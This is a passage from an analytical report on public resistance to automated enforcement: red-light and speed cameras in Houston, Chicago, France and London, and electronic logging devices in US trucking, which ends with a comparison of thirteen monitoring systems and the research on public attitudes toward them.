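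Camera supporters cited police figures showing the reverse, as in Streetsblog's *Crashes Doubled After Houston Banned Red Light Cameras* (2015). Those figures lack a comparison group, and Gallagher and Fisher found a similar rise at the Dallas intersections, where the cameras were still running. Streetsblog's *More People Will Die as a Result of Texas Red Light Camera* (2019) objected that their paper was an unpublished outlier that had swayed the Texas legislature. An economics journal published the paper the following year, with nearly identical results. Morel notes in *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras* (2020) that those results still conflict with most earlier research, which found that cameras cut crashes by 10 to 20 percent.

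Texas banned red-light cameras statewide in 2019, though a few cities argued that their existing contracts exempted them, according to TCCRI (2019), a conservative policy institute that welcomed the ban. Gallagher thinks cameras could still work at intersections that have many side-on collisions year after year, but he would rather redesign intersections. Newer equipment may also work better. In *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, Cheng, Dong and Pang (2025) found a sustained fall in accidents near cameras in a Chinese city. Those cameras recorded constantly and used machine learning to detect many kinds of violation, so they could deter dangerous driving in general, whereas Houston's punished only red-light running.

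### Chicago: a corrupt contract and a tenth of a second

Chicago's red-light network grew to 384 cameras, the most in the country, and produced more than $600 million in fines and fees, according to Prison Legal News' *Red Light Traffic Camera CEO Sentenced for Corruption in Ohio and Illinois*. The *Chicago Tribune* exposed the bribery behind the network in 2012. John Bills, an assistant transportation commissioner, had helped Redflex Traffic Systems win $131 million in contracts between 2002 and 2011, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Former City Hall insider gets 10 years in red-light camera scam*.

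Redflex hired Bills's friend Martin O'Malley and paid him bonuses as the city added cameras, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General. O'Malley testified that he often gave the money to Bills in envelopes over restaurant meals. Redflex won a $33 million contract without competition, then a $66 million contract for nearly 250 more cameras, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Bills received $2,000 per camera, plus holidays and a Mercedes, according to Prison Legal News' *Red-Light Camera Company to Pay $20 Million Settlement to City of Chicago*.

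Bills was sentenced to ten years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Redflex CEO Sentenced To 30 Months For Corruption* records the sentence of Karen Finley, the company's former chief executive. Redflex paid the city $20 million. As a city official, Bills had helped decide how many cameras Chicago needed, and he earned more in bribes each time that number rose. The bribes are not evidence that the cameras misread traffic lights.

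The timing of yellow lights raised a separate doubt, about whether the tickets were fair. A car travelling at speed *v*, whose driver takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a rate *a*, needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

During a yellow light lasting *y* seconds, the car can cover a distance of *vy*. If the driver is too close to stop but too far away to reach the intersection in time, no lawful choice is left. Traffic engineers call this stretch of road the dilemma zone, and it disappears only when:

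*y* ≥ *t* + *v* ÷ 2*a*

A driver who is traveling at 30 mph (44 feet per second), reacts in one second and brakes at 10 feet per second squared needs a yellow light of 3.2 seconds. A three-second yellow leaves a dilemma zone of about 9 feet, and a 2.9-second yellow widens it to about 13 feet.

Federal guidance sets a minimum of three seconds for yellow lights. In early 2014, while changing contractors, Chicago began ticketing drivers for violations it had previously rejected, in which the yellow light had lasted as little as 2.9 seconds. That October, the city's inspector general found that the change had produced about 77,000 extra tickets, worth $7.7 million. The city went back to the three-second minimum. In 2017, it extended the grace period after the light turns red from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, on the advice of Northwestern University researchers. They had found that the cameras reduced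 injury crashes by about 10 percent, because the drop in angle crashes outweighed the rise in rear-end ones.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in mostly Black and Hispanic postal areas received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in mostly white areas. Cameras issue tickets without regard to race, but the city decides where to put them, and wide, fast roads encourage violations. Late penalties could also more than double an unpaid $100 fine, which was hardest on people short of money.

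Suspicion about revenue has a basis because cameras earn less when drivers commit fewer violations. In Dallas, a newly monitored intersection produced more than 6,000 tickets in its first year and about 66 percent fewer in its second, according to Gallagher and Fisher. At $75 a ticket, revenue would fall from about $450,000 to $150,000, before subtracting unpaid fines. Each Houston camera cost almost $90,000 a year to run, so a camera that changes drivers' behaviour can come close to losing money.

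A city that relies on fines, or a contractor that earns a fee for each ticket, gains from a shorter yellow light or a camera site where drivers are easily caught out. Lengthening the yellow may prevent the same violations for almost nothing, but it cuts the income. Even if officials never act on this incentive, drivers cannot easily know that. Paying the contractor a flat fee would remove part of the problem, but the city would still have a reason to want more tickets.

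Chicago replaced Redflex and kept its cameras without putting them to a binding public vote. The city's 2025 budget included projected revenue from additional speed cameras.

### France: sabotage during the yellow vest protests

On 1 July 2018 the French government lowered the speed limit from 90 to 80 km/h on about 400,000 kilometres of two-way rural roads with no central barrier. More than half of the country's road deaths occurred on such roads. Higher oil prices and taxes were also making fuel more expensive, and the government had cut taxes on income from capital. People in rural areas with little public transport could not avoid buying fuel or using these roads. In November, protesters in yellow safety vests began blocking roads across France over a planned increase in fuel tax.

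Speed cameras connected the two grievances. Many rural protesters saw the lower limit as an extra tax, collected through fines, according to The Local's *Dozens of France's new 'invincible' speed cameras have already been vandalised* (2019). Attacks on the cameras had begun well before the protests. A government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, dates the first wave to January 2018, just after ministers announced the 80 km/h limit, and the second to mid-November.

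Published estimates of the damage range from a quarter of the fixed cameras to about 80 percent, largely because they count different things. *'Yellow vest' protesters vandalize more than half of France's speed cameras* (Casiano, 2019) reports the interior minister's statement in January 2019 that vandals had hit 60 percent of the network, a figure that included cameras people had only painted or covered. The ministry later said, in its answer to a parliamentary question, Gouttefarde's *Dégradations des radars automatiques* (2018), that vandals destroyed nearly a quarter of fixed cameras between November 2018 and March 2019. From January 2017 to January 2021 the ministry counted 1,663 cameras destroyed, 1,948 heavily vandalised and 24,160 cases of light damage. France had roughly 4,400 traffic cameras in 2018, so people must have attacked many of them repeatedly.

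Damage to speed cameras cost the French state about €660 million over 2018 and 2019, according to The Connexion's *France speed camera damage 'cost €660m and death rise'*. Cameras still recorded 12.2 million speeding offences in 2019, down 10.9 percent, according to *La sécurité routière en France* (2020), the yearly report of ONISR, the national road safety observatory.

The official evaluation of the lower limit, by the public research centre Cerema (2020), measured average speeds on the affected roads:

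| Period | Average speed |
|---|---|
| June 2018, before the change | 86.4 km/h |
| July to December 2018 | 82.7 km/h |
| January to June 2019 | 83.4 km/h |
| July to December 2019 | 83.1 km/h |

ONISR (2019) linked the rise in early 2019 to the wrecked cameras, because speeds had started climbing in November, when the main wave of vandalism began. But the rise was small, and Cerema had seen the same pattern of a sharp drop followed by a slight increase in a trial of the lower limit from 2015 to 2017. In Toronto, by contrast, the share of drivers speeding at former camera sites roughly doubled after Ontario's ban. Cerema measured rural roads in general, so it could have missed a sharper increase near particular cameras. French drivers also still had to watch for mobile cameras and police.

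Deaths on the affected roads fell by about 10 percent over the 18 months after the change, or 331 fewer than the average for 2013 to 2017 would imply, after adjusting for the season. On all other roads they rose by about 2 percent. Cerema used those other roads as its comparison group, and divided one ratio by the other:

0.90 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 0.88

This gives an estimated reduction of 12 percent, with an error of up to 3.6 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because motorways and city streets differ from rural roads and also had cameras vandalised.

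The vandalism's effect on road deaths is much harder to estimate. Mediapart reported that 253 people died on the roads of mainland France in February 2019, 37 more than a year earlier, and that officials blamed the damaged cameras. If the underlying risk were the same in both months, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eleven. Over the whole year there were 3,244 deaths, four fewer than in 2018, according to ONISR's *Accidentalité routière 2019* (2020).

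Critics of the cameras drew the opposite conclusion. *Dégradation des radars* (2019), by the motorists' group 40 millions d'automobilistes, pointed out that deaths had been falling while 60 percent of cameras were out of action. But the lower speed limit was reducing deaths at the same time, so a stable or falling total could hide some harm from the vandalism. Deaths on roads outside the 80 km/h rule rose by 52, or 9 percent, in the first half of 2019. The missing cameras may not explain that rise, because more than three-quarters of fixed speed cameras stood on national and departmental roads, which include most of those covered by the lower limit. The government also blamed the weather. Neither side can isolate the effect of the missing cameras from these totals.

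The protests changed the policy. Complaints about the limit made up 15 percent of the free contributions to the national debate that President Macron held in response. In December 2019 parliament let departments, the French equivalent of counties, restore the 90 km/h limit on some of their roads, and the first did so in January 2020.

Support for the lower limit meanwhile rose from 30 percent in April 2018 to 48 percent in June 2020, according to a summary by Cerema (2020). The limit added an average of about 50 seconds to a 50-kilometre journey, though drivers thought it added more than two minutes. The government might have found the limit easier to defend if it had waited for these results, but in early 2019 it was facing weekly protests and had little more than half a year of data.

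The government also replaced the destroyed cameras outside motorways by the end of 2020, using models on tall posts that are harder to reach. People damaged dozens of the new cameras within months of their introduction, but vandalism had fallen to about its 2016 level by 2022, according to the interior ministry's answer to Lelouis in *Sur l'ampleur de dégradation des radars* (2023). The 2022–23 budget provided for 4,700 cameras of all types, according to The Connexion's *Speed cameras return to action in France with 4,700 radars*.

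### London: a charge that outlasted its opponents

London's Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) charges drivers of more polluting cars and vans £12.50 for each day they drive in it. Most petrol cars from 2006 onwards and diesel cars from late 2015 onwards are exempt. Cameras read number plates, and software checks them against vehicle records and payments. The zone opened in central London in April 2019 and expanded to inner London in 2021 and to the whole city on 29 August 2023.

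The last expansion provoked most of the backlash. People in outer London depend more on cars, and owners of older vehicles would have to pay more than £3,000 a year if they drove every working day. Most respondents to the public consultation had opposed the plan. In July 2023 the Conservatives held the outer London seat of Uxbridge and South Ruislip by 495 votes, after a by-election campaign that centred on the ULEZ. Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, blamed the policy for Labour's defeat and urged Sadiq Khan, the city's Labour mayor, to reflect on it.

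Vandals in London, some of whom called themselves Blade Runners, cut the cables of Ultra Low Emission Zone cameras, sprayed their lenses and stole them. The Metropolitan Police recorded 351 cameras damaged and 159 stolen between April and August 2023. That December, someone blew up a camera in Sidcup, south-east London, with a homemade bomb. Transport for London, which runs the zone, repaired cameras and sent out vans with mobile ones.

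Drivers largely complied anyway. Transport for London reported that 96.7 percent of vehicles seen in London met the standards in September 2024, up from 91.6 percent in June 2023. Some of the increase would have happened without the expansion, because people routinely replace old cars.

The effect on the air is harder to measure. Transport for London estimated in 2025 that roadside levels of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from vehicle exhaust that harms the lungs, were 27 percent lower than they would have been without any of the zone's three stages. That estimate depends on a model of which vehicles drivers would otherwise have bought. Researchers at Imperial College London looked for a sudden change when the central zone opened in 2019 and found a fall of less than 3 percent. Their method would miss the effect of drivers who had replaced their cars months earlier to avoid the charge, so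 the two results conflict less than they appear to. But the last expansion alone probably reduced nitrogen dioxide by much less than 27 percent, since nine in ten vehicles already complied.

That high starting rate also helps explain why the scheme survived. Most drivers never had to pay the charge, and those who did could avoid it permanently by changing vehicles. The mayor raised the fund that paid people to give up polluting vehicles from £110 million to £210 million and opened it to every Londoner who owned such a vehicle. The High Court rejected a challenge by five councils eight days after the by-election.

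Khan also had eight months between the start of the expansion and the mayoral election in May 2024. His Conservative opponent promised to scrap the expansion, and he beat her by 11 points. Labour won Uxbridge two months later by 587 votes. Londoners were voting on many other issues, so neither result shows that they approved of the ULEZ, but together the results removed the political threat to it.

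### Why two networks were rebuilt and one was not

| | Money | Public consent | Benefit people could see | Ease of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | $44 million in fines | Narrow vote for removal | No fall in total crashes | Harder, at busy intersections |
| Chicago | Over $600 million, with a corrupt contract | No binding vote | Fewer injury crashes, but disputed tickets | Harder, at busy intersections |
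| France | Loss of about €660 million in two years | None sought at first, then local choice over the limit | Fewer deaths, visible only in later statistics | Easy on isolated rural roads |
| London | Daily charge, with grants for replacing vehicles | Hostile consultation, then the mayor's re-election | Cleaner air, mostly invisible | Easy, but mobile vans filled gaps |

Evidence of benefit did not decide these disputes. The French speed limit has the best safety record of the four policies, but it met the most destructive opposition. Its benefit, a lower national death toll, was hard for individual drivers to notice, while each of them had to drive more slowly. London's cleaner air was no easier to notice, but far fewer people there had to change what they did, and the city helped many of them pay for the change.

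Sabotage did expensive but temporary damage. France and London could replace their cameras because the laws authorising them stayed in force, and the French protesters' lasting gain was a change in the speed limit law. Opponents in Houston needed only a majority in one referendum. The contract ruling briefly brought the cameras back, but they went off for good once the council repealed the law that authorised them.

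## Electronic logs in American trucks

An electronic logging device (ELD) stays in a truck's cab and records whenever the truck moves, whereas a traffic camera checks a truck only as it passes. The ELD is a compliance monitor, a system that continuously checks whether a rule is being followed and reports breaches. Since 18 December 2017, federal regulations have required ELDs in most American long-haul trucks. Drivers then obeyed the limits on their hours much more often, but crashes did not fall. By late 2026, regulators were removing dozens of ELDs from the market because some of their makers had allegedly helped customers cheat.

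### From paper grids to engine data

The United States has limited truckers' hours since the late 1930s to keep exhausted drivers off the road. Under the current rules, a driver hauling freight may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window that starts when they begin work, and must then take 10 hours off. The window normally keeps running while a driver waits at a warehouse. Nearly all truck drivers earn money only for the miles they drive, FreightWaves reports, so they lose both time and pay when they wait.

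Truck drivers used to record their own hours by drawing lines on a printed 24-hour grid. Someone who had driven for 14 hours could draw 11, or keep a second logbook to show inspectors. To prove a log false, an inspector needed evidence such as a fuel receipt showing that the truck had been somewhere else. Lockridge (2026) reports in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* that people called the logs "comic books". Discussing Karen Levy's book on surveillance in trucking, Levinson notes in *'Data Driven' Review* that truckers, their employers and their customers had all evaded the limits on driving hours for as long as the limits had existed.

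An electronic logging device (ELD) connects to a truck's engine and records when the engine starts and stops, how far the truck travels and roughly where it is. It switches the driver's status to "driving" once the truck is moving. The driver can correct other entries but is not supposed to be able to change driving time to rest. If a truck moves from 6 a.m. to noon and from 1 p.m. to 7 p.m., the log shows 12 hours of driving, one more than the law allows. The data normally stays with the trucking company until an inspector asks for it at the roadside or in an audit. The inspector can then order the driver off the road.

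An electronic logging device cannot detect what a driver does while the truck is parked, so a driver who spends three hours loading freight can still record that time as rest.

### The lawsuits

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents drivers who own their trucks, went to court twice. The first case concerned a 2010 rule by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which would have required electronic logging devices only at carriers with a poor record of following limits on driving hours. Drivers feared harassment, because a dispatcher could see from the device that a tired driver had stopped with two legal hours left and order the driver back onto the road. A federal statute required the agency to ensure that carriers did not use such devices to harass drivers. In 2011 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, threw out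 the rule because the agency had not dealt with that problem.

Congress responded in 2012 by ordering the agency to require ELDs far more widely. The agency's rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (Federal Register, 2015), prohibited carriers from using the devices to push drivers to break the hours limits or drive while ill or tired.

OOIDA sued again. It argued that the rule did too little to protect drivers from harassment and that constant tracking violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. It also argued that the devices recorded too little, because drivers would still enter their non-driving time by hand although the statute called for automatic recording. In 2016 the Seventh Circuit rejected all three arguments. It found that the agency had now addressed harassment adequately, and that inspectors could read the logs without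 a warrant because trucking is a pervasively regulated industry. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

### Protests and exemptions

Truckers had no legal options left, so they protested in Washington that October and held rallies around the country in early December. DiGiacomo (2017), a trucker of almost 40 years, told a House committee in November that electronic logging devices would force people to drive when tired and rest when they were not, and that large carriers wanted less competition.

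The protests did not delay the deadline, but some trades that asked for exemptions got relief. UPS got a technical reprieve, and the Motion Picture Association got an exemption for drivers who serve film sets. Congress repeatedly denied the agency money to enforce the mandate against livestock haulers, who had argued that animals suffer when a truck has to stop so its driver can rest. The rule itself exempted trucks from before model year 2000, which the U.S. Department of Transportation has since affirmed.

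OOIDA petitioned for a much broader exemption, for small trucking businesses with less than $27.5 million in annual revenue. The analyst Avery Vise estimated that these made up 95 percent or more of all trucking companies, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The agency refused in 2018. Unlike an exemption for film crews, this one would have left little of the mandate.

### Why large carriers wanted the mandate

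Many large carriers had used electronic logs for years, so the mandate cost them little. It also threatened the advantage that rivals gained by cheating. At an average of 55 mph, a driver who keeps to the 11-hour limit covers 605 miles a day. One who drives 13 hours and falsifies the log covers 715 miles, or 18 percent more, with the same truck, and so can charge less per mile.

Large carriers also had more use for the data. Transport Topics' *ELDs Have Improved HOS Compliance in First Year Since Full Implementation* describes fleets using it to coach drivers and to match available trucks with loads. An owner who drives the company's only truck has little need for either. Large carriers can also leave spare trailers at customers' sites, so a driver can drop off an empty trailer and leave with a full one. A small carrier's driver often has to wait while the customer loads the truck, and the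 14-hour window keeps running.

Small carriers held out longest. In DC Velocity's *Take this ELD and love it*, the safety consultant John Seidl guessed six weeks before the deadline that 30 to 40 percent of drivers had yet to comply, mostly at smaller fleets. *A Whirlwind of Last-Minute ELD Preparations* (Lockridge, 2017) suggested that some holdouts were probably still hoping the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association would stop the mandate.

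### What happened to violations and crashes

The government had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. Supply chain researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this prediction with data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared the smaller carriers most likely to have waited for the deadline with a control group of eight large carriers that had installed ELDs years earlier, for which the mandate changed little.

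The researchers' own article, MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, gives the raw changes between 2017 and 2018:

| | Inspections finding an intentional hours violation | Unsafe driving violations per week | Crashes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | 10.6% → 6.0% | +43.4% | +11.6% |
| Carriers with 2 to 6 trucks | Fell | +18.6% | Rose by a similar amount |
| Large carriers | Almost unchanged, from a low level | +6.5% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

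Most of the improvement in compliance with hours-of-service rules came in two steps. Among owner-operators, the share of inspections that found an intentional violation fell to 8.0 percent after the mandate began, and to 6.0 percent after 1 April 2018, when penalties became stricter. The share then levelled off, probably because inspections are rare enough that some drivers still thought cheating was worth the risk.

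The published study adjusts for other differences. The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that the study found single-truck carriers had 43 percent fewer hours violations after the mandate but 26 percent more unsafe driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely. Their crashes did not decrease and may have increased.

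The evidence that crashes did not fall is stronger than the evidence that they rose. Freight was booming in 2018, which gave drivers a reason to hurry. The researchers controlled for national freight volumes and the number of registered carriers, but owner-operators, who keep the extra revenue, may have responded to the boom more strongly than employees of large fleets. The data also ended five months after strict enforcement began, too early to show whether drivers eventually adjusted.

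Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding. He compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after and found a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry, as CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* reported. His comparison had no control group, and the two periods covered different seasons. It also combined carriers of all sizes, so it could miss an increase among small carriers. He did not dispute the findings on crashes.

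### How compliance can improve without safety

The limits use driving hours as a proxy for tiredness, which is only one cause of crashes. Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours, at an average of 55 mph, and recorded 11 hours. Once an electronic log enforces the 11-hour limit, the driver can either give up 55 miles of pay or average 60 mph, and the log would show compliance in both cases.

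Let *F* be the number of crashes that tiredness causes and *H* the number that hurried driving causes. If the monitor cuts the first by a share *a* but raises the second by a share *b*, then:

change in crashes = *bH* − *aF*

Suppose that tiredness causes 10 of every 100 crashes and hurried driving causes 30. A monitor that prevents 40 percent of the crashes caused by tiredness avoids four. But if crashes caused by hurried driving rise by only 15 percent, that adds 4.5, which is more than the monitor prevents. These figures are invented, but the researchers cite earlier work that linked fatal truck crashes much more closely to unsafe driving than to fatigue.

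A working paper quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking argues for another explanation, unrelated to speeding: drivers over the hours limit already took extra care because a crash during those extra hours could expose them to severe legal liability. If so, stopping them from driving those hours prevented fewer crashes than the government had assumed.

Regulators could respond by monitoring speed as well. OOIDA's magazine, Land Line, warned that safety campaigners would use the study to argue for devices that cap a truck's speed. The government has since withdrawn its proposal to require such devices, saying that trucks moving more slowly than surrounding traffic are a hazard.

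### Devices that falsify their own records

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration let manufacturers certify their own electronic logging devices. A manufacturer declared that its device met the technical standard, and the agency added the device to a public list from which carriers could choose. Some manufacturers paid for independent testing, but a carrier that wants to cheat has no reason to prefer a tested device. The same conflict of interest arises whenever a regulated firm, such as an AI developer, chooses and pays for its own monitor.

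Drivers at one 200-truck fleet swore in court documents that their electronic logging device (ELD) provider routinely edited logs on demand to give them extra hours, according to CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026). Overdrive's *ELD registry cleanup* reported that another provider's device had let a driver work for 47 hours before a deadly crash.

In December 2025 the agency announced stricter vetting. Staff would check each applicant's contact details, technical specifications and photographs of the device, then compare the application with earlier ones, including those for revoked devices (CDLLife, 2025). The comparison mattered because companies had been re-registering revoked devices. The agency did not require independent testing.

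The FMCSA also began removing more devices from its list of certified devices. It revoked 38 in 2025, over 80 percent more than the year before, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). On 12 November 2026 it removed 133, including 12 that their providers had withdrawn voluntarily. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reported allegations that some providers had erased driving time by telephone while trucks were on the road, and that some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph. Deleting hours without deleting miles would produce such speeds. A truck that covers 650 miles in 10 hours averages 65 mph, but if someone deletes five of those hours, the log implies 130 mph.

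Carriers have 60 days to replace a revoked device, after which inspectors may order their drivers off the road. Honest carriers that chose a device from the government's own list therefore have to pay for a replacement because the regulator did not check devices earlier. The agency often has not explained what was wrong with a particular device. It reinstated Forza ELD, one of the devices it removed in November, about a week later.

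Revoking a device's registration may not remove the underlying software. *Uncovering the ELD Software Security Gaps* (Wilkens, 2026) cites researchers at a freight industry association who said that dozens of registered devices may run on the same platforms. The American Trucking Associations, the main trade group for carriers, and the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which represents roadside inspectors, want independent certification, which Canada already requires.

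The inspectors' alliance also studied carriers that officers had cited for tampering during a three-day inspection campaign in May 2026. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that these carriers' crash rate was an estimated 55.7 percent higher than that of other carriers. This doesn't show that tampering caused the crashes. Inspectors also took more of these carriers' vehicles off the road for defects, which false logs don't cause, so carriers that tolerate cheating are probably careless about other things too.

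### Rigid limits or equal enforcement

Most opposition to ELDs was opposition to detection. OOIDA's members would still have objected to a device that measured driving time perfectly. But as with Houston's red-light cameras, the critics had a good argument about safety. If a driver starts at 6 a.m. and a warehouse holds the truck for five hours, only nine hours remain before the 14-hour window closes at 8 p.m. The driver has lost two of the 11 hours of driving allowed and has a strong reason to hurry. With paper logs, drivers could falsify their hours to make up for such delays, which may sometimes have been sensible.

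They also let carriers plan on illegal hours every day. Compliant fleets then lose business to cheats, and fleet operators said this was still happening under ELDs (Mahoney, *ELD loopholes fueling fraud, driving good carriers out of business, experts warn*). Exempting small carriers would have made the problem worse, because owner-operators had by far the highest rate of violations before the mandate. Even OOIDA supported the agency's removal of the 133 devices (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals*). An owner-operator who obeys the limits has as much to lose from a cheating competitor as a large fleet does.

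The drivers' complaint is a better argument for changing the limits than for letting them falsify their logs. Scott and his colleagues also suggested more flexible hours, particularly to help small carriers with delays at loading docks. FMCSA plans two trials for 2027, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026). One would let drivers pause the 14-hour clock, and the other would let them split their rest in new ways. If the clock makes drivers hurry, those who can pause it should commit fewer speeding violations than those who cannot.

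## What the cases share and where they differ

How well a system works is evidently a poor guide to whether it survives. American regulators kept electronic truck logs although crashes did not fall, while Ontario banned speed cameras that made drivers slow down. The table compares 13 cases. The time given for each usually runs from the system's launch or announcement to the decision that ended or changed it. For the IRS and Chicago, it runs from when the problem arose or became public.

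| System | Who was monitored | Main kind of error | Main opponents | Route | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | Unemployment claimants | False findings of fraud | Claimants, legal advocates, federal officials | Lawsuits, political pressure | 22 months | Repaired |
| Robodebt, Australia | Welfare recipients | False debts | Recipients, welfare groups | Court cases | About 3 years | Dropped |
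| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents | Huge repayments for small mistakes | Parents, journalists, a few MPs | Press, parliament, courts | 10 years | All-or-nothing rule dropped |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Welfare applicants | Needless investigations | Welfare recipients' council | The city's own pilot | Under 6 months | Dropped |
| IRS letters and audit selection | Taxpayers | Demands for returns already sent, biased selection | Congress, accountants, researchers | Lobbying, a published study | Weeks (letters), 8 months (audits) | Repaired |
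| US bank reporting plan | Account holders | None, as it never started | Banks, their customers, Republicans | Lobbying | 5 months | Dropped |
| Pix rule, Brazil | Customers of payment firms | None known | A congressman, Pix users | Social media | 2 weeks | Dropped, then revived |
| Ontario speed cameras | Drivers | Fines for owners who were not driving | The premier, some drivers, vandals | Provincial law | Almost 6 years | Dropped |
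| Houston red-light cameras | Drivers | Few known | Residents | Referendum | 4 years | Dropped |
| Chicago red-light cameras | Drivers | Tickets after short yellow lights | Drivers, press | Inspector general's review | Under a year | Repaired |
| French speed cameras | Drivers | Few known | Rural protesters | Sabotage, protest | 18 months | Kept, but speed limit relaxed |
| London emission charge | Owners of older vehicles | Few known | Outer London drivers, councils | Court, sabotage, elections | Not stopped | Kept |
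| Electronic truck logs | Truck drivers | Missed violations | Owner-operators | Lawsuits, protests | Not stopped | Kept, with many devices removed |

### Errors and backlash

Michigan and Australia fit the claim that inaccuracy causes backlash. Ontario, Houston and France count against it, because drivers there fought cameras that mostly recorded violations correctly. The American bank plan and Brazil's Pix rule also count against it, because governments abandoned them before either had led to a known false accusation.

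Some very inaccurate systems lasted for years, notably Robodebt and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, both of which affected people who received benefits. Governments backed down within weeks or months on Brazil's rule, the American bank plan and the mistaken IRS letters, which affected people of all incomes. A proposal is easier to abandon than a running system, which explains part of the difference, but the IRS letters came from a running system.

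People may tolerate many errors that they expect to affect someone else. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults about software that screens air or ferry passengers for criminals and terrorists. Each respondent read about software that had wrongly flagged between 1 and 30 of 200 passengers, and chose whether to prioritize catching criminals or protecting innocent passengers' privacy. From these answers, the researchers estimated that people would accept about 26 false positives per 200 air passengers and 22 per 200 ferry passengers.

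The scenarios contained at most four real criminals, so 26 false positives would mean a precision of 13 percent or less. Whether the software caught four criminals or none made no detectable difference to the answers. But being flagged had mild consequences in the scenarios. Police looked through the passenger's data and always recognised the innocent, whereas a flag in Michigan could cost a claimant thousands of dollars. Finns also trust their police more than most people trust theirs.

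*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared benefit claimants, who would bear the errors, with people who would not. The researchers asked 987 Americans and 1,462 people in the UK whether a public servant or an AI program should decide welfare claims. The program was usually faster but wrongly rejected more claims. On average, Americans accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and people in the UK accepted 5 points more. In both countries, claimants were about 6 points less willing than other people to use the AI, on a 100-point scale.

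Some participants guessed the other group's answers. People who did not claim benefits overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, even though the UK participants earned money for accurate guesses. An official who has never claimed benefits could easily make the same mistake. The gap between the groups is modest, though, and a further experiment complicates it. When 800 Americans chose between two AI programs, non-claimants reacted more strongly than claimants to the highest error rates.

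### Why accuracy gives little protection

Ontario's ban is strong evidence against the claim that accuracy protects a system from backlash, and Houston's referendum is further evidence against it. London's cameras survived, but probably because few drivers had to pay. In Toronto, by contrast, about half the vehicles on some streets were speeding before the cameras arrived. When half the public breaks a rule, a more accurate detector can anger more people. Truck logs also had many opponents, but large carriers supported them because they wanted their rivals monitored.

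Many drivers support speed cameras without accepting the limits the cameras enforce. For *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026), Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 American drivers. Nearly three in four supported cameras in places with a high potential for speed-related crashes, and 88 percent supported more police there. But 49 percent agreed that keeping up with traffic was safer for them than obeying the limit. In focus groups, many drivers said it was acceptable to drive about 10 mph over the limit. Someone with these views could sincerely support speed cameras and still feel that their own ticket was unfair.

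Majority support has not ended political opposition to speed cameras in the state of Georgia either. *Survey-Based Evaluation of Public Perceptions of Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) found that 71 percent of 502 Georgia drivers supported cameras in school zones. In 2025, while the survey was under way, two bills in the state legislature proposed to abolish them. The survey probably overstates support, because it recruited partly through a school safety programme and 76 percent of respondents had a university degree. Sixty percent of respondents strongly favoured sending the ticket to whoever was driving, and 37 percent strongly agreed that it was unclear how the revenue was used.

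How a camera programme's purpose is explained can change public support for it. In one American experiment, respondents read one of several short descriptions of a programme. Support was 71 percent among those who read that cameras would reduce racial bias and encounters with police, compared with 57 percent among those who read a neutral description, according to Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases if Used as a Tool to Limit Interactions With Police*. *The end of speed traps and ticket quotas* (Ralph, Barajas and colleagues, 2024) found that support also rose when the text presented cameras as a way to prevent ticketing for revenue.

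Streetsblog USA's *Four Ways to Build a Better Automated Enforcement Program* (2022) reported that the revenue message made people two and a half times more likely to support cameras. If 57 percent of the comparison group supported them, this is probably a ratio of odds, which would put support among people who received the message at about 77 percent. It cannot be a ratio of percentages, because support would then exceed 100 percent.

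A safety message worked more selectively. *Seeing Speed Clearly* (Ralph, 2025) compared 377 people who read it with 377 who read the neutral text. The message raised support only among people who had rated speeding as less dangerous than drunk driving or texting at the wheel, though they made up most of the sample. In all these experiments, people read a single message and heard no opposing argument, whereas Ontario's drivers spent weeks hearing their premier call the cameras a cash grab.

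### When human review helps

Human review worked fairly well in Australia before Robodebt, when officers looked for payslips before claiming a debt. It often failed elsewhere, as it did with Michigan's investigators, Dutch benefits officials and Amsterdam's caseworkers. Judges can fail too. The Dutch Council of State approved the all-or-nothing rule for years despite knowing its "disastrous consequences", according to the parliamentary inquiry described in NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

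The Australian officers had evidence the computer did not have and were free to reach a different answer. Michigan's investigators often lacked both advantages. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Avola, a Dutch program that advises caseworkers on benefits, relies on an outdated official record. If the caseworker trusts the result, an eligible person can lose a benefit even though a human made the final decision.

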